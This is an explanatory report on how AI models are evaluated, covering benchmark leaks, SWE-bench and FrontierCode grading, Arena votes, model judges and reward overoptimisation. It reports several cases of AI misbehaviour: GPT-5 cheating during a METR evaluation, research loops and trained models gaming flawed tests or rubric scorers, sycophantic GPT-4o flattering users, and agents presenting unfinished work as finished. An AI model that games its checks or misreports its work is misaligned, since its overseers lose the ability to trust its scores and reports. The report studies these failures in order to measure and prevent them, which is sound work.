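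To look for leaks more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, including ones from Anthropic and Google, about each problem for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the wording or the exact fix for some problems. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one problem when given only its ID. This shows that the models had seen some of the material in training, but not how many points they gained from it. OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro, where the same method found fewer and milder leaks.

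Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed". Epoch runs only the 484 problems it has validated on its own computers. In February 2026 it significantly upgraded its scaffold, the software that gives a model its instructions and tools, so a difference between scores from before and after the upgrade may come from the scaffold.

### Saturation and a change of order

A newer version of a benchmark can rank models quite differently from a saturated older version. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) gives scores for two versions of Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on command-line tasks. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, also made the two SWE models.

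| Model | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Terminal-Bench 4 |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-2 | 92.8% | 27.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 91.4% | 55.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 89.9% | 57.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.8% | 37.3% |
| Grok 4.6 | 88.4% | 20.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 88.3% | 21.5% |
| SWE-1.7 | 81.5% | 7.6% |

SWE-2 comes first on the older version and fourth on the newer one, where it scores less than half as much as GPT-6 Astra. Six of the seven models are within 4.5 points of each other on version 2.1. On a test of 100 questions, a score of 90% has a standard error of 3 points, so chance alone could produce much of their ranking. The versions may also test somewhat different skills.

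### Would a maintainer merge it?

Code can pass every test and still be unacceptable to a project's maintainers. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) cites METR experiments in which models with high benchmark scores often wrote changes that maintainers would not accept. The FrontierCode benchmark, which Cognition launched in June 2026, measures whether a maintainer would merge a model's change into the project.

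The maintainer writes a list of criteria for each task in advance. A solution scores zero if it fails any of the criteria marked as blockers, such as a correctness test or a limit on which files the change may touch. Otherwise its score is the weighted share of all the criteria it meets, including minor ones such as readable code. Programs check most of the criteria that code can check, and a language model judges style. The grader also runs the agent's own tests on the original, faulty code, where they should fail if they can catch the bug. To avoid the pylint problem, a language model can adapt the maintainer's tests to the names that a solution uses.

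Each task took a maintainer more than 40 hours. The 150 tasks in the first version therefore took at least 6,000 hours, or about three years of full-time work. Some of that time went into testing the grading. The task's author tries to get a passing score for bad code, as a lazy or dishonest programmer might, then writes an unusual but valid solution to see whether the grading wrongly rejects it.

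The result is still open to argument. In one task, the model must write a function that prints warnings and use it throughout a project. Claude Opus 4.8 used it for the first line of each long warning and printed the remaining lines directly. Users would see the same text, and a less strict maintainer might have merged the solution. But it fails a blocker, because a later change to the function could send the two parts of a message to different places.

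In October, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced larger tasks with 43% more blockers. Many of the criteria cover things a good programmer would do without being asked, such as fixing the same bug everywhere it occurs. Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 45.5%, compared with 54.6% on version 1.1. Across the eight models Cognition compared, the gap between best and worst grew from 11 points to 28, and SWE-2 fell from third place to sixth.

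In 80% of the new tasks, the reference solution differs from the change that the project merged, often because reviewers found edge cases that the original had missed. The benchmark is therefore stricter in places than the decisions it is meant to imitate. Cognition said at the launch that it had no plans to publish the tasks. Keeping them private guards against leaks but prevents outsiders from auditing them, and Cognition also enters its own models in the benchmark. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2.1* (2026) reports 41.3% for SWE-2.1, up from 24.1% for SWE-2, and 47.3% for Opus 5.5, nearly two points higher than a month earlier.

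### Right once, or right every time

Even when everyone accepts a benchmark's questions and answers, the scoring rule can change the results. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 simple prompts, such as counting the mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The prompts come in 136 families of four close variants, and each model answered every prompt six times.

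Under the usual rule, a model's score is the share of its answers that are right. The stricter rule estimates the chance that a model gets a whole family right four times over, which takes 16 correct answers. If $c_j$ of the six answers to prompt *j* are right, a family's score is

$$R = \prod_{j=1}^{4} \frac{\binom{c_j}{4}}{\binom{6}{4}}$$

Suppose a model makes one mistake in its 24 answers to a family of prompts. Its ordinary score is 96%. But only 5 of the 15 ways to pick four answers to the failed prompt leave out the mistake, so its strict score is 33%.

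| Model | Single try | Right every time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

The five best models score 96% to 98% on a single try but average 86% under the strict rule. The two rules rank the models in almost the same order, but the gaps between models differ. Opus 5.5 trails GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on a single try and by 29.4 under the strict rule. Someone who reads every answer and can ask again may reasonably prefer the single-try score, while a company that runs a model unattended has more use for the strict one.

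The strict rule also increases the effect of testers' small decisions on scores. Opus 5.5 refused to answer 1.6% of the time, and counting refusals as failures lowered its score by 4.4 points. Kelly and colleagues count refusals as failures because the tasks are harmless. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 35.3% at its low reasoning setting and 67.6% at its highest.

The 14% failure rate can't be generalized to everyday questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that at least one earlier model had got wrong. Individual human raters got 90.8% of the original prompts in each family right, and nobody has measured people under the strict rule.

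### The scale of a capability index

An index cannot simply average benchmark scores, because benchmarks differ in difficulty and few models have taken all of them. A common solution is to give each model *m* a capability *C* and each benchmark *b* a difficulty *D*, and to find the values that best fit all the scores at once. A simple version predicts that

$$\text{Score}_{m,b} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

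where *a* sets how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%.

The scores don't determine the scale. Adding 100 to every *C* and *D* leaves each prediction unchanged, and so does doubling them all while halving every *a*. Someone therefore has to set the scale by choosing two reference points. In Epoch AI's published table for its index, Claude 3.5 Sonnet has exactly 130 and GPT-5 exactly 150, both without error bars, so these are probably the reference points. If so, one point is a twentieth of the distance between two models released about 14 months apart.

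Epoch AI's rankings seem fairly robust. Epoch normally leaves out models from before 2023 and models with fewer than four benchmark scores, and when it relaxed those rules, the largest move was from 97th place to 102nd. But using a single score means assuming that one underlying ability explains most of the results, and it hides differences between models. In Cognition's November figures, for example, GPT-6.2 Sol leads Gemini 4 Neon 66% to 45% on ProgramBench, a coding test, but trails it 61.5% to 65.2% on Terminal-Bench 4.1.

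The distances between models' scores are less reliable than their order. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI has units that always stand for the same amount of improvement, as degrees Celsius do for temperature. Suppose three models, released a year apart, score 130, 140 and 150. On another scale, they could score 130, 135 and 150. Their order would be the same, but progress would accelerate instead of being steady.

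People draw large conclusions from such distances. Epoch AI gives a range of 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold for the acceleration it found in 2024. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR gives a similar range for the later speed-up at Anthropic. Epoch calculated its range by resampling its data, a method that cannot detect whether the scale itself is stretched.

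### METR's November update

METR's "time horizon" uses units that are easier to interpret. It is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that a model completes half the time. But multiplying the human time by the same factor does not add the same difficulty for a model each time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

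Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish doubles every 3.6 months. Measuring how long people take on such tasks is expensive, because timing three people on each of 50 week-long tasks would take 6,000 hours.

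Estimating how long tasks take people costs less than timing them, but errors in the estimates can change the results. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that if the human times are all too high or too low by as much as people typically differ from one another, METR's time horizons shift by a factor of 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, so the pace of improvement is better established than the horizons themselves.

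Much of research also has no answer key. Citing MIT Technology Review, Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added some tasks of this kind. Models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Other researchers might have judged the evaluations more generously, but taste alone is unlikely to explain why none were found useful.

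### What happens when an agent can query a flawed benchmark

Rerunning an experiment helps a research loop rule out gains due to luck, but not gains due to a flawed test. Suppose an agent is trying to improve a coding model and can run SWE-bench Verified without limit. If a change makes the model more likely to guess the function name that the pylint tests require, the gain will appear on every run. The 82 flawed problems are worth 16 points, so a loop that keeps the highest-scoring changes will tend to accumulate ones that exploit the flaws, even if the agent isn't trying to cheat.

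The agent doesn't need to see the hidden tests. If results are reported for each problem, a single run can test one guess on each of the 82 flawed problems, so 5,000 runs allow 5,000 guesses per problem. An agent that chooses training data could also add the projects' release notes, which would teach the model about fixes such as `edit_only` while looking like a sensible way to teach it about software.

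Some agents do cheat. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) reports that an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning during an evaluation found many cases of cheating. FrontierCode describes looking for such tricks in advance, with help from Devin, but an automated research loop can make far more attempts than that search can.

Scoring the final model on questions the loop has never used reveals memorised answers and lucky guesses, but it misses flaws that the old and new questions share, such as a model grader that gives higher scores to a certain style of code. To find such flaws, someone has to read the high-scoring solutions and judge whether they are good.

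## Can human votes serve as a target?

In FrontierCode, a maintainer decides in advance what counts as good code, whereas an arena lets its visitors judge the answers. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two anonymous models side by side, and votes for the better one or declares a tie. Nobody has to write an answer key, so an arena can rank models on cover letters as easily as on maths. A research loop could therefore use votes as a target for qualities that no program can check. But votes arrive slowly, and they partly reflect things other than quality.

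The best-known arena began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena (later LMArena, now Arena), a research project at UC Berkeley. It had about 240,000 votes when Chiang, Zheng and colleagues described it in *Chatbot Arena*. By mid-2026, Arena counted more than 82 million votes and 10 million monthly users. It also sells detailed evaluations to companies, including AI laboratories. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reports annualized revenue of $100 million from these sales.

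### From votes to ratings

Counting wins isn't enough, because a model that meets weak opponents wins more often. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each AI model a rating *R* and predicts every vote from the difference between two ratings. On the scale of Elo ratings, familiar from chess, the probability that model A beats model B is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+10^{-(R_A-R_B)/400}}$$

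Logistic regression finds the ratings that make the actual votes most probable. It minimizes the same kind of loss as pretraining, with votes in place of tokens.

The formula for the number of benchmark questions also gives the number of votes needed to confirm a lead, with *V* set to 0.25 and the gain *δ* equal to the expected share of wins minus one half. The table assumes that the two models are compared only with each other, and it counts only decisive votes (those that aren't ties).

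| Lead in points | Expected share of wins | Decisive votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 64.0% | 100 |
| 50 | 57.1% | 380 |
| 10 | 51.4% | 9,500 |
| 2 | 50.3% | 240,000 |

Leads at the top are usually small. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 led the text ranking in the first week of September 2026 with 1507 ± 5 points from 27,189 votes, while Claude Opus 4.6 had 1505 ± 4 from 72,099. Every model in the top ten had at least 1492 points, so the first should beat the tenth only about 52% of the time.

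### What a ten-point lead costs

If reading two answers and voting takes a minute, the 9,500 votes needed to check one experiment for a ten-point gain would take about 158 hours of people's time. A loss reading in *autoresearch* takes five minutes of computer time. At that loop's pace of 2,000 experiments a week, all 82 million of Arena's votes would cover about a month of experiments.

Comparing two models on a public arena takes even more votes, because they are mostly matched against other models and each rating has its own error. Confirming a ten-point lead takes roughly 38,000 votes across the two models. Repeating the comparison with newly trained models, to rule out seed noise, would take as many votes again.

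Votes are more practical for large differences and rare decisions. A hundred votes can confirm a 100-point lead, so a team could use votes to choose among a few finished candidates. A loop that needs a score every few minutes would need a substitute, such as a reward model trained on past votes.

### The case for asking people

For many requests, a person's preference is close to what an evaluation should measure. If someone asks for a wedding toast, their choice between two drafts is better evidence than any answer key. Arena similarly argues that understanding human preference is a critical part of evaluating systems designed for human use.

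The questions are also mostly new, which makes it hard for a developer to train on the test. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) report in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that about 7% of the questions from December 2024 appeared word for word in January 2025, whereas a benchmark with a fixed list repeats all of its questions.

### Private tests and unequal data

Singh and colleagues studied 2 million votes on 243 models, covering January 2024 to April 2025. Many of the team worked at Cohere, which enters its own models in the arena. They found that some developers privately tested many unreleased versions of a model and published only the best score. Between January and March 2025, they counted 27 private versions from Meta and 10 from Google.

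Publishing the best of many noisy scores overstates a model's quality, as it does in a research loop. Singh and colleagues and LMArena's operators disagree about how much. Singh and colleagues simulated versions whose ratings varied around 1200, but they report the gain inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. LMArena's operators object in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the gain depends on how much variation the researchers chose to put in. They estimate the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and say it shrinks to nothing as new votes come in. If that means 3,000 votes per version, a simple bell-curve calculation gives about 14 points, so their figure is plausible as the effect of luck alone.

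Singh and colleagues also entered two identical copies of a Cohere model, Aya-Vision-8B. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, and four other models scored between them. LMArena replied that the error ranges overlap, so the difference is noise. That is correct, but a developer who can hide the lower score still benefits from the noise.

New votes remove the part of a gain that comes from luck but leave the part that comes from real differences between the versions. The operators see no problem with the remaining gain, because they think a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. Their argument depends on the version with the most votes also being the most useful one.

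Developers also get data from the arena, because their models receive the visitors' questions. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. To test how much such data helps, they fine-tuned one small model on three data mixtures and compared each version with Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult arena questions.

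| Share of arena data in fine-tuning | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate on ArenaHard doubled while the score on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, fell slightly, so a model can improve a lot at arena-style questions without improving at an exam. LMArena points out that a language model picked the winners on ArenaHard, so the experiment doesn't show how many human votes the model would gain from the extra data.

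Retiring models can also distort the rankings. The arena had almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, often without announcing it. The Bradley-Terry model can compare a retired model with a newer one through opponents they have in common, but only if voters keep asking similar questions. Between April 2023 and January 2025, however, the share of questions in languages other than English rose from 23.9% to 43.5%. In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, retiring one model halfway through changed the final ranking.

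### Llama 4 and the current rules

In April 2025, an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on LMArena, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that many users assumed it was the version Meta had released to the public. The public version gave shorter answers, without the expressive, emoji-filled style that had done well in the arena. LMArena's operators wrote, in a statement quoted by Willison (2025), that Meta should have made it clearer that its entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". They published more than 2,000 head-to-head results and added the public version to the arena.

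The rules are now stricter. Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a developer who wants a score before a model's public release must confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical, and Arena removes the model if they differ. If a developer tests a model anonymously and then releases it, Arena labels its score preliminary until enough new votes come in. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* dates that label to September 2025.

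Arena also discards some votes. It limits how often the most repeated questions count, which removes about 10% of votes. It also drops conversations in which a visitor tries to find out which model is answering, and removes voters whose choices look arbitrary.

Singh and colleagues had wanted every private score published and a public cap on private versions, suggesting three at a time. The current rules include neither, so developers can still test several versions, see the scores privately, and choose the one that voters like best.

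### Length, formatting and tone

Voters like long answers. In LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), the group then running the arena tried to separate a model's style from the substance of its answers. It added four measurements to the regression: the difference between the two answers in length, and in the number of headers, lists and pieces of bold text. With ratings converted to the regression's own units, the prediction becomes

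$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_A-\beta_B+\gamma \cdot z)}}$$

Here *β* is a model's strength, *z* holds the four style differences, and *γ* holds their weights, which the regression learns from the votes. If the same two models are compared many times and A tends to win when its answer is unusually long, the regression attributes some of A's wins to length.

The weight for length was 0.249, while lists, headers and bold text had weights between 0.019 and 0.031. If LMSYS measured each difference in standard deviations, an answer one standard deviation longer than one from an equally strong model wins about 56% of the time, which is equivalent to a lead of about 43 rating points. If model A leads model B by 30 points but its answers are typically one standard deviation longer, B would lead by about 13 points after the correction for length.

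On the August 2024 leaderboard, the correction moved GPT-4o mini from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th. Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

The correction assumes that length has the same effect in every vote, and that an answer isn't longer because it is better. The second assumption often fails. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question, where working through the steps can make an answer both longer and more accurate. The regression would then remove some of the credit the model earned for quality, along with the credit it got for padding. Style also affected votes on search differently from votes on ordinary chat, so in August 2025 Arena made its search leaderboard default to ratings without style control.

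Bias can also come from habits that the regression omits, which at first included tone. Arena later used a language model to classify the tone of each answer, and found that very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. When the regression included tone and emoji, Grok-3 and Meta's experimental Llama 4 fell in the ranking. Cheerful answers may also be better on average, so this correction has the same weakness as the one for length. A research loop rewarded for a style-controlled rating could still gain by exploiting some other habit that the regression omits.

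Other biases are easier to correct for. In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons partway through, and noticed that voters favored the answer on the left. An answer's position doesn't affect its quality, so correcting for this bias removes nothing of value.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI trained an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's main model, partly on user approval, and had to withdraw it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company scores each answer during reinforcement learning with several reward signals, whose weights shape the model's behavior. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes involving memory and more recent data.

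Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

Before release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, and none of the release tests measured it. OpenAI went with the evaluation and A/B test results over the testers' impressions, and later called that "the wrong call".

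The rollout finished on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI had noticed a problem and changed the model's system prompt. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

More votes would not have prevented this. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so a larger A/B test would have been easy to run. It would probably have confirmed that people liked the model, because a click records how an answer feels when someone reads it, before they have acted on it. A research loop that targeted the A/B result would have kept the update.

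OpenAI called its account an early assessment and did not report how the model behaves without the thumbs signal, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the problem that signal caused. OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process and planned a trial phase for volunteers. It also committed to holding back a model over problems with its behavior, even if the A/B tests look good and the only evidence of a problem is testers' judgment.

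### Failures that users don't notice

People can also vote for an answer because they miss its errors. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had crowd workers, experts and language models judge deliberately flawed answers. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes.

This matters more when a model works as an agent, because much of its work is hidden from users. Arena's leaderboard for agents, launched in June 2026, relies less on votes and more on what happens in real sessions, such as whether users download the files an agent makes or ask it to try again. In October, Arena added an Alignment Index, which tracks failures such as taking actions the user didn't authorize or presenting unfinished work as finished.

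At first, the index relied largely on users' objections to detect failures. According to Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes*, Arena changed this in November because users were missing failures. In one of its examples, a user asks an agent to turn notes into slides and include everything, but the slides cover only seven of the eight points. Language models from several laboratories now read each sampled session in full, and Arena records a failure when most of them agree. Measured failure rates generally rose, but the models' ranking stayed broadly the same.

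## Can a model judge replace human raters?

Arena turned to language models because users were missing failures, but most people who use a model as a judge want to save time and money. On *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark of professional work, an expert took 109 minutes on average to assess a model's output, at a cost of about $86. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) got verdicts on short chat answers from a mid-tier Google model for about a tenth of a cent each. At that price, a research loop could use thousands of verdicts in every iteration for a few dollars.

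On ordinary answers, model judges agree with people nearly as often as people agree with each other. They become less reliable once a training run or an agent optimises for their scores.

### Pairwise judges, rubric scorers and reward models

A pairwise judge reads a question and two answers and picks the better answer, as an arena visitor does. A rubric scorer marks an answer against written criteria, such as "mentions the maximum safe dose". Both are usually ordinary language models prompted to do the task.

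A reward model is a language model modified to output a single number instead of text. Developers train it on many human comparisons of answers until it gives higher scores to the ones people preferred. The training uses the Bradley-Terry formula, applied to answers instead of the arena's models.

### Agreement with people, and among people

Competent people disagree about answers, so no judge can agree with all of them. The useful comparison is between how often a judge agrees with people and how often people agree with one another. Four studies report both figures.

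In GDPval, experts and a grader built on GPT-5 each compared a model's work with a professional's. Three papers from 2026 also used both people and a model as graders. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, they gave partial credit for answers to business cases. In *EUDAIMONIA*, they decided whether an answer committed a particular violation. In *MKA*, they decided whether professional work met each item in a rubric.

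| Study | Measure | Judge with people | People with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| *GDPval* | Agreement on which work is better | 65.7% | 70.8% |
| *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* | Scores within 10 points | 40% | 46.7% |
| *EUDAIMONIA* | Same yes-or-no verdict | 86.7% | 88.9% |
| *MKA* | Same yes-or-no verdict | 96.2% | 99.8% |

In the first three rows, the judge's agreement with people is close to people's agreement with each other, but people's agreement is sometimes low. Two coin flips would agree about half the time, so the experts in GDPval agreed with each other only moderately more often than chance. The small gap in EUDAIMONIA could be due to chance, because it is based on 90 answers. MKA has the highest agreement, but its judge disagreed with people nearly 20 times as often as people disagreed with each other.

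Agreement also depends on which people a study asks. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, used 1,600 news summaries that three experts and five crowdworkers had already rated. One judge's scores had an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts' ratings and 0.04 with the crowdworkers'. The experts' ratings predicted the crowdworkers' no better than the judge's scores did. The crowdworkers weren't answering at random, since each one's ratings had a correlation of about 0.62 with those of the other crowdworkers. The corresponding figure for experts was 0.76, though they had seen each other's scores before their final round.

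When people disagree about what counts as better, a team therefore still has to decide whose view a model judge should apply. The judge can then apply that view cheaply and consistently.

### Order, length, style and authorship

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes a judge's score as a sum:

$$\text{score} = \text{true quality} + \text{bias} + \text{noise}$$

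As with a flawed benchmark, rerunning a model judge doesn't remove its bias. To isolate a bias, researchers change something that shouldn't affect the verdict and check whether it does.

Researchers test a model judge for order bias by showing it the same two answers again with their positions swapped. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) ran this test on summaries of similar length, with no option to declare a tie. Swapping the order reversed between 24% and 53% of verdicts, depending on the judge and the layout. A judge choosing at random would reverse 50%. Most judges favored whichever summary was next to the original article. Allowing ties and having the judge reflect before choosing cut the inconsistency by 44% to 65%.

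Order matters less in other tests. Soumik gave five judges pairs of identical answers, allowed ties, and found almost no preference for either position. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges and found that the favored position won between 50.2% and 69.2% of the time. Two of the more biased judges gave nearly the same verdicts on every rerun, so repeating the test would not have exposed their bias. Rubric scorers are also sensitive to order. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026), balancing the order of the rubric changed the top-ranked answer in 21% to 38% of cases, even for the least biased judge.

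To test for length and style bias, Soumik wrote pairs of answers that should tie. In one set, one answer was a padded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long. In the other set, both answers had the same content, but one used markdown formatting, such as headers and lists. The table shows the share of verdicts for the longer or formatted answer minus the share against it, so an unbiased judge would score zero.

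| Judge | Preference for the longer answer | Preference for markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |

Human raters also prefer formatted answers, but less strongly than most model judges do. On 30 of the markdown pairs, two human raters chose the formatted answer 57% of the time on average, while every model judge except GPT-4o chose it 73% to 97% of the time.

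Studies disagree on how much length affects a judge's verdict. In Zarei and colleagues' study, the longer summary won 74% of decided comparisons, but only 57% once all summaries had to meet a length limit. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict for any of their judges, including models from 2026. This is surprising because even an unbiased judge should often prefer a longer answer when it is more complete. Their method of calculation may partly explain the near-zero correlations.

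A judge may also favor its own answers. GDPval's grader agreed less with experts on work by capable OpenAI models, possibly because of favoritism. But a strong model may score its own answers higher because they are better, so *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares the judge's scores for its own answers with an independent estimate of their quality.

In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) add a further control by taking questions the judge itself got wrong and replacing its answer with another model's equally wrong one. A judge that is merely unsure will often vote for either answer. On a reading test, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers a 33.5% chance of being the better one, and gave other models' wrong answers 7.6 percentage points more. Gemma 2 9B, by contrast, favored itself by 22.9 points on open-ended questions. Roytburg and colleagues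 attribute an average of 89.6% of measured self-preference to uncertainty, though about half of the effects they retested remained statistically significant.

Hiding which model wrote a response also helps reduce bias. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) found no self-preference when judges didn't know who had produced a response. Labeling a response as the judge's own raised its score, and labeling it as another model's lowered it, regardless of who had produced it.

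Judges have also failed in cruder ways, such as giving high marks to empty or irrelevant answers. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which models learned to fool a rubric scorer by adding long evaluations of their own work.

### How far can a model optimise against a judge?

An imperfect judge can still improve a model if optimisation stops early enough. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured when further optimisation stops helping, using models from the GPT-3 family. Human ratings would have cost too much, so the researchers used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels.

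Their simplest way of optimising was best-of-*n* selection, in which a model writes *n* answers and the proxy picks its favorite. They measured how far this moved the answers from the starting model by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. To calculate it, take answers from the new system, find how many times more probable each one is than it was under the starting model, and average the logarithms of those ratios. It is zero if nothing has changed. For best-of-*n* it depends only on *n*:

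$$KL = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence, the true reward, meaning the gold model's score relative to the start, followed

$$R = d(a - bd)$$

Here *a* is how quickly quality improves at first, and *b* is how quickly the proxy's errors reduce the gain. The table uses invented values of *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.25.

| *d* | KL divergence (nats) | Answers per question | True reward |
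|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 4 | 147 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 9 | 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 16 | 24 million | 0 |

The true reward peaks at *d* = 2 and falls back to zero at *d* = 4, while the proxy's score keeps rising, so someone watching only the proxy would miss the decline. The researchers tested up to 60,000 answers per question, so the last row is beyond what they observed.

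This fall must come from the proxy overrating certain kinds of bad answer, which become common only under strong selection. If the proxy's errors were only noise, independent of quality and following a bell curve, the true reward would rise more slowly than the proxy's score but would never drop.

For reinforcement learning, the best fit was *R* = *d*(*a* − *b* ln *d*), with different coefficients. Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better results, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were little better than guessing. A research loop that tries 147 versions of a model and keeps the one the judge scores highest is similar to best-of-147. But its versions build on each other, so the formula can't predict when the loop should stop.

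*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same general pattern in methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted the results, but a quadratic in *d* fitted about as well, so the curve's exact shape remains uncertain. Correcting for length did not prevent overoptimisation.

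Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for how the amount of preference data affects the result. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. Leaving out constants, the best attainable gain is

$$\text{Gain} \propto \sqrt{\min(K, \ln M)}$$

where *K* is the KL divergence the developer allows and *M* is the number of comparisons behind the reward model. Once *K* exceeds roughly ln *M*, further optimisation can't add real quality and may reduce it. Collecting more comparisons raises the limit very slowly. Going from 10,000 to 100,000 would increase the attainable gain by only about 12%.

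The dependence on *M* fitted the experiments well across 600 to 300,000 comparisons, though a plain logarithm fitted some of them about as well. The experiments used a large reward model in place of people, so neither law has been fully tested with human raters.

### Rubrics as rewards

Reinforcement learning is easiest to apply where a program can check the answer. To extend it to medical advice or scientific explanation, developers write a rubric for each question and give every criterion a weight. A model judge checks which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the weight of those criteria as a share of the total, as in FrontierCode but without the blockers.

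Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI trained a 7-billion-parameter model this way on medical and science questions. Some runs used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and others used a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 checked the results but was not used in training.

Under the weak judge, the training reward rose sharply while the panel's scores leveled off. At each check, the researchers looked at the criteria the model had just started to get credit for. On medical questions, the share of these criteria that all three panel members rejected grew from 39% to 65%. Often the judge had given credit for a criterion that required two things when the model had met only one. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the model's score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. Under the stronger judge, the panel rejected 15% to 21% of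 the newly credited criteria on medical questions, with no upward trend, and the HealthBench score was still rising at the end.

Even with the stronger judge, the rubric was still flawed. When the panel used the rubric to compare the medical model with the original, it preferred the medical model on 85.8% of questions. Without the rubric, the same three judges preferred the original on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

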